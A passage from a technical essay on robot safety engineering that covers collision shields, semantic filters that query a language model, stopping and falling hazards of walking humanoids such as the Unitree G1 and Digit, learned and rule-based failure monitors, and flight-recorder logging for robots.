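A shield must also account for what the robot is holding, because a long screwdriver extends the arm's reach. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) simulates a filter meant to keep a carried object from creating a hazard at a battery's two terminals. With exact measurements, the filter reduced the hazard rate from between 18 and 30 percent to at most 0.5 percent for three objects. When the distances were wrong by 20 millimetres, twice the filter's safety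 margin, it reduced the rate only from 26.9 to 9.4 percent. The shape of the carried object mattered at least as much as the position of the terminals.

### The hot drink

Even if every assumption is true, the proof covers only collisions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines physical safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, and distinguishes it from hazards that depend on what a situation means. For example, a robot arm can hold a cup of coffee above a sleeping child in exactly the same posture it would use above a table.

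A shield that stops the robot to protect someone from a bump can itself cause harm, such as a scald. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the example of a robot that spills a hot drink by braking abruptly. The example arm brakes at 10 rad/s², so a cup one metre from the joint slows down at 10 m/s², about the acceleration due to gravity. This would tilt the surface of the coffee by about 45 degrees.

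Engineers could set the shield to brake gently when the arm is carrying a cup. At the planner's ordinary limit of 2 rad/s², the liquid's surface would tilt by only about 11 degrees, but a joint at full speed would take 1.1 seconds to stop. A hand can cover more than 2 metres in that time, so the arm would have to start braking when the hand was more than 3 metres away. At a quarter of full speed, a little under 90 centimetres would be enough. The proof still holds with gentle braking, but the arm has to move slowly and the shield needs a signal that the arm is carrying a cup.

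### Filters that use the meaning of a scene

Semantic safety filters try to supply this kind of information. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built one for a real arm. The system makes a labelled three-dimensional map from camera images. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each object on the map, for instance whether holding a cup of water above a laptop is dangerous. The model's output also determines whether the arm should approach an object more cautiously and whether it may rotate what it is holding. The system turns the answers about position and caution into control barrier functions and corrects the arm's movements 45 times per second.

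Brunke and colleagues tested the language model against a list of more than 50 rules they had written themselves. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99 percent of the listed rules, but only 60 percent of the rules it proposed were on the list. Asking for all the rules at once lowered these figures to 78 and 29 percent. Proposing unnecessary rules is better than missing necessary ones, because the extra rules mostly just restrict the robot's movement somewhat. However, the researchers had adjusted the wording of their questions until the results were good enough, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

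A person then steered the arm by remote control through 40 movements. With a filter that only prevented collisions, a cup of water was in violation of the rules 42 percent of the time in a scene with a laptop and books. With the semantic filter, none of the 40 movements broke the rules. In a separate trial, people moved 132 bottles per hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The zero is less reassuring than the one from the collision shield. It means that the arm obeyed the rules the language model produced, and a hazard those rules didn't cover would not have counted as a violation. The rule against tilting the cup is also only a preference that the program weighs against others, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright. The scenes were static apart from what the robot moved, but a person sitting near an arm that is carrying hot coffee may stand up. Brunke and colleagues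 leave moving surroundings to future work.

*LEASH* (2026) applies written rules earlier, when a language model plans the robot's task. One rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that moisture could damage. Another covers tools that have recently been hot but no longer glow or steam, and a third bars the planner from acting when essential safety evidence is missing. An assessor can read the rules and notice if one is missing, which is an advantage over a policy's weights. But the language model has to recognise when a rule applies, and nobody can prove that it will.

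Some researchers train the filter itself. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes camera images and an instruction, such as to avoid a named object, and tests it in simulation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) examines filters trained by reinforcement learning on a world model's predictions. If the predictions are wrong, the filter can approve an unsafe action. Learned filters may prevent harm that a distance check would miss, but they are opaque policies too, and the induction proof doesn't apply to them without evidence that their predictions are right.

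So a shield makes a policy's opacity harmless for hazards that engineers can express as distances, speeds or energies. For other hazards, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* points out that most filters assume somebody already knows which hazards matter. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by limiting what the robot does. For example, engineers don't need to write a rule about coffee for an arm that carries only foam blocks.

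### Shields that follow people's wishes

A physically safe movement can still frighten the person next to the robot. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) argues that a robot should learn each user's safety preferences and adjust as the user becomes more familiar with it.

Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, put such preferences into a shield. Their robot learned to cross a grid of squares with obstacles, and each user told it, for example, to go around obstacles clockwise. The shield first replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one. It then switches to the user's preferred action if that is safe and the robot's own estimate of future reward, $Q$, is at least as high for it:

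$$Q(s, a_{\text{preferred}}) \ge Q(s, a_{\text{chosen}})$$

This condition keeps preferences from blocking the task, but it also makes them weak. Once the robot has finished learning and always picks the action with the highest estimate, the preferred action can replace that one only if their estimates are equal.

Twenty-six people tried four versions of the robot. They found its behaviour most understandable, and felt safest, when it both followed their preferences and explained its choices. Explanations alone brought no significant improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Following preferences alone did not significantly improve the overall transparency score either. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people may feel disregarded when a robot explains itself but ignores what they asked for.

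The participants rated how safe they felt, which does not measure how safe they were. People who have worked beside an arm for months without an accident may ask it to come closer and move faster. A shield can follow such requests, as long as it uses them only to choose among movements that have passed the physical check. The limits on distance and energy have to stay the same even when a user is no longer afraid of the arm.

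## Stopping a robot that has to keep its balance

Most industrial arms have joint brakes that springs press shut and electricity holds open. If someone cuts the power, the brakes close and the arm stays where it is. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, because it becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without further calculation. The proof for the example arm's shield similarly relies on every braking path ending with the arm at rest.

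A walking humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the emergency stop button. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for a physical emergency brake that can stop a robot if its AI fails. Such a brake works well for a robot arm, but locking a humanoid's joints in mid-stride would also make it fall.

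Machine-safety standards distinguish several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. A humanoid needs power to stay standing, so it can safely make a category 1 stop only if it reaches a posture that needs no power before the power is cut.

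Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the fail-passive gap. The humanoid in their study stops by standing still with its motors on. They tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop, although it is closer to category 2 if the power stays on.

### The balancing policy becomes part of the safety function

An engineer can justify the safety of the example arm without understanding its policy, because neither the shield nor the brakes depend on that policy. But a standing humanoid is safe only while its balance controller works. If that controller is a learned policy, the opaque network is part of the safety function, and an assessor has to judge it along with the sensors and the stop button.

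Manufacturers have published little about which humanoids this applies to. Ding and colleagues used a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, with its original walking controller, which they call proprietary. They don't say whether the controller is learned, but other researchers have trained neural networks to make the same model walk. NVIDIA says Agility trains a control policy for Digit in one simulator, then runs it in a second to expose errors that depend on the first simulator's physics. This doesn't show which program makes the new Digit 5 stop or sit down. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls a humanoid's balance as well as its hands, so in at least that case a very large network helps keep the robot upright.

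*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, says that humanoid robot companies reveal little about how their robots walk. Brooks's impression is that they have added reinforcement learning to an older balancing method that relies on force sensors in the feet. A robot with a purely hand-written balance controller would also fall without power, but engineers could read the program. An assessor should therefore ask which program keeps the robot upright during a stop, and whether the same program was in control when something went wrong.

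### A safety chain with one number missing

Ding and colleagues at Siemens put the G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A conveyor closed off most of the cell. On the open side they installed a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when someone interrupts it. They used certified safety components wherever they could, to find out where in the chain certification stops being possible.

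The chain has three parts: detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain, an emergency-stop button and the electronics that read them handle detection. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, then determines whether the robot must stop. If so, the fail-safe controller sends a wireless message to a program on the robot, and the balance controller brings the robot to a standstill. The robot can't start again until someone has cleared the area and confirmed this at a control panel.

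For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine. In that design, two heavy-duty switches called contactors react by cutting the power.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours, reference design | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 | Can be calculated for the parts installed |
| Evaluation | 5.00 | Can be calculated for the parts installed |
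| Reaction | 1.45 | No figure |
| Whole chain | 7.35 | No figure |

A rate of 1.45 per billion hours means one dangerous failure in almost 80,000 years of continuous operation. Engineers can calculate such a rate because they know how many switching operations a contactor lasts and how reliably the controller detects a stuck one. The whole reference design reaches performance level e, the highest of five grades for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

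A balance controller can fail because of a software fault, a lost sensor signal, a motor at its limit or too strong a push. Nobody has established how often any of these happens to the G1 during a stop, so the failure rate of the whole stop chain is unknown, however reliable its other parts are. Another problem is that the program that receives the stop message runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which is not safety-rated.

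Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the fail-safe controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This result is encouraging for the design, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

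Ding and colleagues' test plan also includes interruptions of the light curtain, by people or by the robot, while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, and emergency stops in the middle of a task. Each scenario is to be tested 20 to 30 times. They report measured stopping times but leave stopping distances at different speeds, the false alarm rate and the effect of lost data packets to a later study. They explicitly do not claim a performance level for the complete humanoid.

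### How much space a slow stop takes up

The time the robot needs to stop determines how far the light curtain must be from it. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

$$S = K\,T + C,$$

where $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, $T$ is the time from the interruption of the curtain to the standstill, and $C$ allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. The standard sets $K$ at 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand.

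In the Siemens cell, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to react. Reading its signal takes up to 10 more, the controller's cycle up to 40, the wireless transmission up to 39 and the reception on the robot up to 20. The mechanical stop takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. The worst case adds up to about 1.1 seconds, so for a walking person

$$S = 1{,}600 \cdot 1.1 + C = 1{,}760 \text{ mm} + C.$$

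The last term is $C = 8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If $d$ is 30 millimetres, $C$ is 128 millimetres and the total is almost 1.9 metres. The shorter side of the cell is 1.5 metres, so the robot could not stay that far from the curtain in that direction.

If the robot could stop mechanically in 0.1 seconds, $T$ would be about 0.2 seconds and the distance would shrink by 1.44 metres, to 320 millimetres plus $C$.

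Even the longer distance is too short in some situations. If the wireless link fails just as someone walks in, the robot may take up to 192 milliseconds to react to the lost signal. That raises $T$ to about 1.27 seconds and $S$ to just over 2 metres before $C$ is added. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, and at half a metre per second it could come up to 55 centimetres closer in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues limit this movement by restricting the robot's route and speed. The formula also assumes that the stop works. If the G1 topples towards the opening instead, its head may land more than a metre from where its feet were.

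### Why the robot can't just brake harder

When a walking robot brakes, its feet push forward against the floor while its body tends to keep going. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and its toes are a distance $d$ in front of it, the robot tips over its toes when its deceleration exceeds

$$a_{\max} = \frac{g\,d}{h},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a height of 0.7 metres and toes 10 centimetres ahead, the limit is 1.4 m/s². The example arm can brake a point one metre from its joint at 10 m/s², about seven times as hard, because someone has bolted its base to the bench.

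The body also moves forward as it slows down, which uses up the distance to the toes. In a common simplified model, which treats the body as a single mass at constant height, the robot can come to rest without another step only if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = d\,\sqrt{g/h}.$$

With 10 centimetres to the toes, that is 0.37 metres per second. If the robot has just planted its front foot and those toes are 25 centimetres ahead, it is 0.94. A robot walking at 0.6 metres per second can therefore stop on the spot at one moment in its stride, but half a step later it must first put down the leg that is in the air. (Real robots can gain a little by swinging their arms or bending at the hips.)

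This is why Ding and colleagues insist that the separation distance be based on a stop that begins while the robot is on one leg. Braking faster reduces the danger from an ordinary machine, but a humanoid that brakes too hard falls, so the stop itself creates a hazard.

A balancing robot is still dangerous after it comes to a standstill, because its balance controller has to keep working for as long as it stands, including while someone approaches to see what is wrong.

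### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

One remedy is to monitor whether the robot could stop safely at any given moment. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this for a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. They count a stop as safe if the robot reaches a stable standing posture within a set time without falling, hitting anything or exceeding its joint limits.

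To train the monitor, the researchers recorded the robot's state at many moments of the task. A simulator started from each of these states, ran the stopping policy and recorded whether the stop succeeded. Most moments are easy to judge, so after each round of training the researchers looked for situations in which the monitor made large errors and sampled those more densely.

In simulation, the final monitor correctly identified 87.9 percent of the states from which a stop would fail and 94.3 percent of those from which it would succeed. A monitor trained on about the same amount of evenly sampled data identified only 78.3 percent of the unsafe states. On five new runs of the real robot, the final monitor identified 94.1 percent of unsafe states and 70.0 percent of safe ones, so it missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in three out of ten safe states.

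These results are limited evidence about falls. In most of the unsafe states, the robot's legs stood still and its upper body hit something while moving to the stopping posture. The correct answers for the real robot came from simulated stops that began in its recorded states, so that test measured the monitor's agreement with the simulator. When the researchers increased the simulated friction of the floor, which makes a braking robot more likely to trip, the monitor recognised 74.7 percent of the unsafe states, compared with 88.8 percent under normal conditions.

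The monitor can also trigger a stop by itself before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop. This requires a cautious threshold, because a stop that begins only once the monitor predicts failure will probably fail. At the most cautious setting Sun and colleagues tabulated, their monitor caught 99.38 percent of the unsafe states in simulation but also classified 38 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. A robot with that setting would keep interrupting its work.

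One group of researchers argues that a learned monitor with an accuracy above 99 percent meets the requirements of safety integrity level 2, a grade on a scale related to performance levels. Ding and colleagues think such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but they disagree with the rating because a prediction learned from data doesn't provide a failure rate that anyone could certify. The two papers share three authors. The more cautious position is right, because 99 percent is a share of simulated states from one task. It doesn't cover a fault in the monitor's computer, or a floor with more grip than those in the training data.

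The monitor also adds to the opacity. Sun and colleagues trained both the policy that does the task and the policy that stops the robot, so a safe stop in their system depends on a chain of learned networks. They can show only that, for one task in one known place, the monitor's predictions of when a stop would fail usually match the simulator's results.

### Falling with less force

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still fall in a controlled way. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a small network that monitors a G1 for signs of an unavoidable fall and hands control to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to limit the damage. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trained robot spread its legs to lower its centre of mass and formed a triangle with its arm to distribute the impact.

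Experiments support the case against simply cutting the power. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared a robot controlled by a trained policy with one whose motors produced no force during the fall. The unpowered robot had the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several peaks above 400 newtons. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines training with padding, so that the robot turns in the air and lands on its protected parts.

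All of these policies aim to protect the robot. A bystander might benefit from a slower fall or a padded shoulder, but a robot that spreads its legs and puts out an arm also covers more floor. To show that controlled falling protects people, researchers would have to reward the policy for falling away from a dummy standing next to the robot and measure how hard the robot hits it.

A lighter robot would do less harm, but weight would have to come down a very long way. If a robot of 35 kilograms, roughly the weight of a G1, falls so that its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases

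$$E = m\,g\,\Delta h = 35 \cdot 9.81 \cdot 0.5 \approx 172 \text{ J}.$$

Thumm and colleagues describe a shield for robot arms that allows 1.6 joules for a blunt contact with the chest, less than a hundredth of that. The comparison is rough, because only part of the energy would go into the person and the limit marks the onset of pain, not serious injury. It still shows that a falling humanoid is a different kind of hazard from an arm that nudges someone.

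Brooks doubts that we can learn much about large robots from small ones. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight. Its body also falls twice as far, so the fall releases sixteen times as much energy. Brooks points out that humanoids are supposed to do human jobs in places built for people, which limits how small manufacturers can make them. However light the robot is, the 23 kilograms that a Digit 5 can carry would also release about 225 joules if they fell one metre.

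### Sitting down before the power goes off

A robot that kneels or sits has a lower centre of mass and more of its body on the floor. If it then loses power, it may slump a few centimetres instead of falling from its full height. Kneeling or sitting can therefore bring a humanoid close to the fail-passive state that a robot arm already has.

Agility adopted this approach after other measures proved insufficient, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. By its third generation, Digit's only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication. Later versions had an onboard safety controller and could make a controlled stop before the power went off or when they lost communication. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers because of the risks from their movement and stability.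 Automation World reports that the onboard controller's safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest grade. That grade doesn't measure how reliably the legs keep the robot upright.

Digit 5, the first model meant to work without barriers, can stop, sit down or move out of a person's way. Its response depends on what kind of human presence it detects, according to Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. An onboard NVIDIA computer runs the software that detects people. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that a supervisor can also stop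 the robot with a handheld device from FORT Robotics, and that Digit 5 will ship in 2027.

The video shows that the robot can kneel in time when its makers have set up the scene. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished demonstrations in general reveal nothing about the rare, messy situations that decide whether a robot is safe. But in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says of safe work near people that "we have solved it". The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, however, describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

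Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size walking robot, and recalls being much too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago. Brooks expects that humanoids won't be approved for areas shared with people until someone develops a much safer way for them to walk on two legs. Brooks's essay predates Digit 5, so it doesn't assess whether sitting down is enough to keep people nearby safe.

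Whether a walking robot can stop safely by sitting down depends largely on how it gets from walking to sitting. An assessor needs to know how long this takes from the worst moment in a stride with a full load, how often it fails, and what happens if the power or a sensor fails halfway down. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to sit. A person approaching at 1,600 millimetres per second would have to be almost 3.4 metres away when the robot first has a clear view of them, and someone who comes around the corner of a warehouse shelf may be much closer.

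## Detecting and recording failures during operation

Even a robot that stops well needs something to trigger the stop. Light curtains and shields react when a person comes too close, but not when the robot has picked up the wrong bottle or is losing its grip on a heavy part. Runtime monitors are programs that check for such problems while the robot works. Those built for learned policies mostly estimate whether the robot is about to fail at its task.

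### Signs of trouble

A monitor can compare the robot's camera images with those from successful runs and raise an alarm if the scene is too unfamiliar. But a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so the alarm can be false. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple method of this kind raised an alarm in 76 percent of successful runs.

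Engineers can also train several networks for the same job and measure how much their outputs disagree. The networks should agree in familiar situations, where the training data determine the output, and disagree in unfamiliar ones. But networks that learned from the same scenes can share a mistake, such as avoiding moving objects instead of people, and they will then agree on the wrong movement.

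Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A method called STAC compares the overlapping parts and treats contradictions as a warning. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC did poorly when a task had several good solutions, because a robot also changes its plan when it settles on one of them.

Lack of progress is easier to interpret. A network estimates from the images how far the robot has got through its task, and the monitor raises an alarm if the robot falls behind earlier successful runs. The alarm tends to come after the mistake, and the monitor can miss a danger to people, because the robot's elbow can move towards someone while the task is progressing normally.

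Other monitors use the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) reports that when a vision-language-action model fails, its activity tends to end up in the same region whatever the task. A small network trained on successes and failures from some tasks can therefore detect failures in others. On new tasks, the network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one in 78 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These models remain sensitive to changes in their surroundings, so *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training on deliberately altered scenes makes such a monitor more robust.

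### One detector, step by step

Römer, Kobras and colleagues' own detector, FIPER, combines unfamiliar input with uncertainty about the next movement. It needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage near people because producing such examples could injure someone. It works as follows:

1. The policy's image-processing part turns the camera images into a list of numbers, which goes to two extra networks. One has random weights that never change. The other has learned to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The more their outputs differ, the less familiar the scene.
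2. The policy generates between 30 and 256 plans for the same situation. For each future moment, the program sorts the planned hand positions into small cells and calculates how widely they scatter.
3. The program adds up each of the two scores over the most recent steps, so that a brief oddity doesn't trigger an alarm.
4. If both sums exceed their thresholds, the program raises an alarm.

The measure of scatter in the second step is the entropy

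$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that fall into cell $c$. If 16 of 32 plans go left around an obstacle and 16 go right, and each group stays within one cell, the entropy is 1. If all 32 plans end up in different cells, it is 5. The average distance between plans could be large in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy has no clear way to proceed.

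To set a threshold, engineers collect successful runs and note the highest score in each. Suppose they have 50 runs and will accept false alarms in at most 10 percent of successful runs. They then use the 46th-lowest of the 50 scores as the threshold. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent. With $M$ runs and a permitted rate $\delta$, the threshold is the score in place

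$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

counted from the lowest. This is a form of conformal prediction, the method that also sets the margins of some camera-based shields. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) use versions in which the threshold changes during a run, because scores rise and fall even when all goes well.

The number of runs limits how low a false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee. With ten runs, as in FIPER's two tasks on real robots, the lowest is 1 in 11. The choice of runs matters too. If a robot delivers its part but bumps a fitter on the way, someone who checks only whether the task was completed will count the run as a success, and the monitor will then treat the bump as normal.

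### How many failures, how many false alarms, how early

In three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER detected about 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. The false-alarm rate varied widely by task. It was 7 percent when a robot had to push a chair under a table, a task in which FIPER detected every failure, and 56 percent when a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped object into place. The real tasks had only 20 test runs each. In one of them, folding a rope into a pretzel shape, FIPER detected all ten failures, but with so few failures the true detection rate could be as low as 69 percent.

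These figures come from a threshold calculated separately for each moment of a run. The guarantee doesn't apply to it, because a run has many moments at which its score could cross the threshold. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, detection fell to 72 percent and false alarms to 16 percent. That false alarm rate is still well above the permitted rates, which ranged from 1 to 10 percent. The guarantee holds only under the conditions of the calibration runs, and Römer and colleagues had deliberately changed the sizes of blocks and the positions of targets. A robot in a shop will also meet conditions that differ from those of its calibration runs.

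FIPER's first alarm came, on average, after 30 percent of the maximum length of a run. This doesn't show how much warning it gave, because the failure may have begun earlier. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured the warning time by having a vision-language model mark roughly when each failure began. They compared several detectors with their own, ReAP, which learns from both successes and failures. One part of ReAP assesses the current image. Another predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next planned movements, and an alarm from either part is enough. The results for two robot models on simulated household tasks were:

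| Detector and robot model | Failures detected (percent) | False alarms (percent of successful runs) | Average alarm, relative to the start of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 68 | 7 | Later by 49 percent of the run |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 81 | 27 | Earlier by 8 percent of the run |
| FIPER, π0 | 85 | 12 | Later by 18 percent of the run |
| ReAP, π0 | 78 | 5 | Earlier by 4.5 percent of the run |

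The timings leave out failures that a detector missed. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to FIPER on OpenVLA. OpenVLA normally produces the same action every time, so Liu and colleagues had to create artificial variation for FIPER to measure. Still, an alarm that comes halfway through a run, after the run has already gone wrong, can only limit the damage.

Computation also takes time. FIPER needed 225 milliseconds per check on a powerful graphics processor because it generates many plans. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in that time. The part of ReAP that uses only the current image took about 10 milliseconds. On a real robot with two arms, ReAP's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm) was about 80 percent across three tasks. On simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, it was 68 percent,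 compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

FIPER's novelty score may miss people near the robot because it uses the policy's own image processing, which filters out details that don't affect the policy's actions. This helps avoid false alarms from visual noise, but if the policy has learned to ignore people who sit still, the filter may remove them too. ReAP avoids this problem by using a separate image network.

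All the policies in FIPER's tests had learned by imitation. The example arm's policy outputs a spread for each joint, which could serve as a measure of uncertainty. But its training included a bonus for randomness, so a wide spread may only mean that several movements were about equally good.

### A hundred needless stops for each failure

Dangerous failures are rare in a robot that is fit for use, and this makes false alarms a bigger problem than the percentages suggest. Suppose a robot fails dangerously once in 10,000 work cycles, and a monitor detects 95 percent of such failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal cycles. This is an invented monitor, and a much better one than FIPER or ReAP. In 10,000 cycles it will catch 0.95 failures on average and stop the robot needlessly about 100 times. The probability that an alarm is real is

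$$\frac{0.95 \cdot 0.0001}{0.95 \cdot 0.0001 + 0.01 \cdot 0.9999} \approx 0.009,$$

or less than 1 percent.

If a cycle takes a minute, the operators will see about 100 false alarms in a week of continuous work before they see a real one. They will soon expect, correctly, that the next alarm will be false too. Some will restart the robot without looking, and others will ask for a higher threshold or switch the monitor off during a busy shift. Each needless stop may also bring someone up to the robot to check it, which is itself a risk if the robot is a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

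Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would leave about one needless stop per failure caught. Guaranteeing that rate with the ranking method requires at least 9,999 successful runs, which a factory could record in a week. But the threshold would have to be much higher, so the monitor would miss more failures.

Engineers could instead require two monitors to agree that a failure has occurred. If their errors were independent, two monitors like the hypothetical one would both raise a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 normal cycles and would still both detect 90 percent of failures. In practice, errors tend to coincide. At one setting, the two parts of ReAP raised false alarms in 13 and 14 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs. If those errors were independent, both parts would be expected to raise false alarms in two or three of the same runs, but they did so in six.

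A less disruptive response to an alarm helps more. If the robot only slows down until the score falls again, as the example arm does when its shield intervenes, operators can tolerate 100 false alarms a week. Römer and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the setting according to what is at stake. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but someone has to check every false alarm. Where failures could endanger people, they suggest triggering the alarm as soon as either of FIPER's scores is too high. With the moment-by-moment thresholds, this caught nearly every failure but raised false alarms in 95 percent of successful runs. A less sensitive threshold caught 93 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 57 percent of successful runs.

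The hypothetical monitor would reduce dangerous failures from 1 in 10,000 cycles to 1 in 200,000 if it detects 95 percent of failures, every alarm comes early enough and the stop works. For a walking robot, the stop may itself need a stoppability monitor. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor detects at least 95 percent of failures, engineers need it to detect 59 in a row. At one failure in 10,000 cycles, collecting that many would take more than a year of nonstop operation. Developers therefore cause failures deliberately, and an assessor has to ask whether these resemble the ones that will occur on their own. Until someone can answer that, a learned monitor is a reasonable extra precaution, but a manufacturer shouldn't use its detection rate to justify a weaker shield or a shorter stopping distance.

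### Monitors made of written rules

A rule-based monitor compares measurements, such as the distance to a person or the force at the gripper, with fixed limits. Each alarm has a definite reason, and an assessor can read all the rules before the robot starts work. An alarm for a person within half a metre is correct whenever a person is there, even if no accident would have followed. But the monitor detects only what its rules cover, so a distance rule won't detect that the robot is handling the wrong bottle.

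Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, describes a rule-based monitor with computer-checked proofs. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs apply to the very code that runs. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. From these it calculates one of four risk levels, each of which has its own action:

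| Risk level | Action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Excessive speed raises the level to at least "warning", and excessive force raises it to at least "danger". The proofs show that the monitor always picks an action its policy table permits for the calculated level, never picks a more drastic action than the table requires, and lets the robot continue only when the level is "safe". Rashid also ran the code on seven invented situations and got the expected results, but had not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors.

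The theorems hold for every possible choice of limits, so they remain valid even if someone sets the stopping distance to zero and the monitor lets the robot come far too close. The proofs also take the measurements as given. If a camera reports that a person is 2 metres away when the real distance is 20 centimetres, the monitor will follow its rules correctly and still classify the situation as safe. Engineers could add a learned detector's failure score as another input, but a proof about the rules would then show only that the robot stops when the score is high, not that the score is high when the robot is about to fail.

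The rules can also be wrong for a hazard. The monitor assesses each moment separately, so it treats a still hand and a hand moving quickly towards the arm the same if they are at the same distance, whereas a shield accounts for how far the hand could move. If the arm clamps someone's fingers against the bench, the contact force triggers a protective stop, which may leave the fingers trapped, and backing away is not one of the four actions. An assessor can find such gaps by reading a page of definitions, which is the rules' main advantage over a learned detector.

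### A flight recorder for robots

Some failures will get past every monitor and will have to be investigated afterward. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. ("Black box" here means the recorder, not an opaque network.) They argued that investigators need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible.

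With a hand-written controller, an investigator can follow the code from a recorded sensor reading to the movement. With an opaque policy, the investigator has to run the network again, so the recorder must keep whatever it takes to reproduce the action:

- **Inputs.** The recorder stores them exactly as the network received them, with the time. Ordinary compressed video isn't good enough, because compression alters the pixels and may alter the action. If the policy has a memory, its hidden state belongs in the record too.
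- **Version of the weights.** The example arm's 11,084 numbers take up about 44 kilobytes, so the recorder can hold the whole network. For a model with billions of weights, it can store a digital fingerprint, provided that the manufacturer keeps a copy of every version it has installed.
- **Actions.** These include the policy's outputs and any random numbers behind them. A diffusion policy starts from random noise, so the same images can lead to different movements.
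- **Shield interventions.** The record has to show where the shield located the person, which checks failed and what the motors actually did.

Without a record of the shield's interventions, an investigator may blame the policy for a movement the shield caused. An intervention can also disrupt the policy's later actions. In simulations by Römer and colleagues, a safety filter that steered the arm off its path cut the average success rate from 91 to 4 percent.

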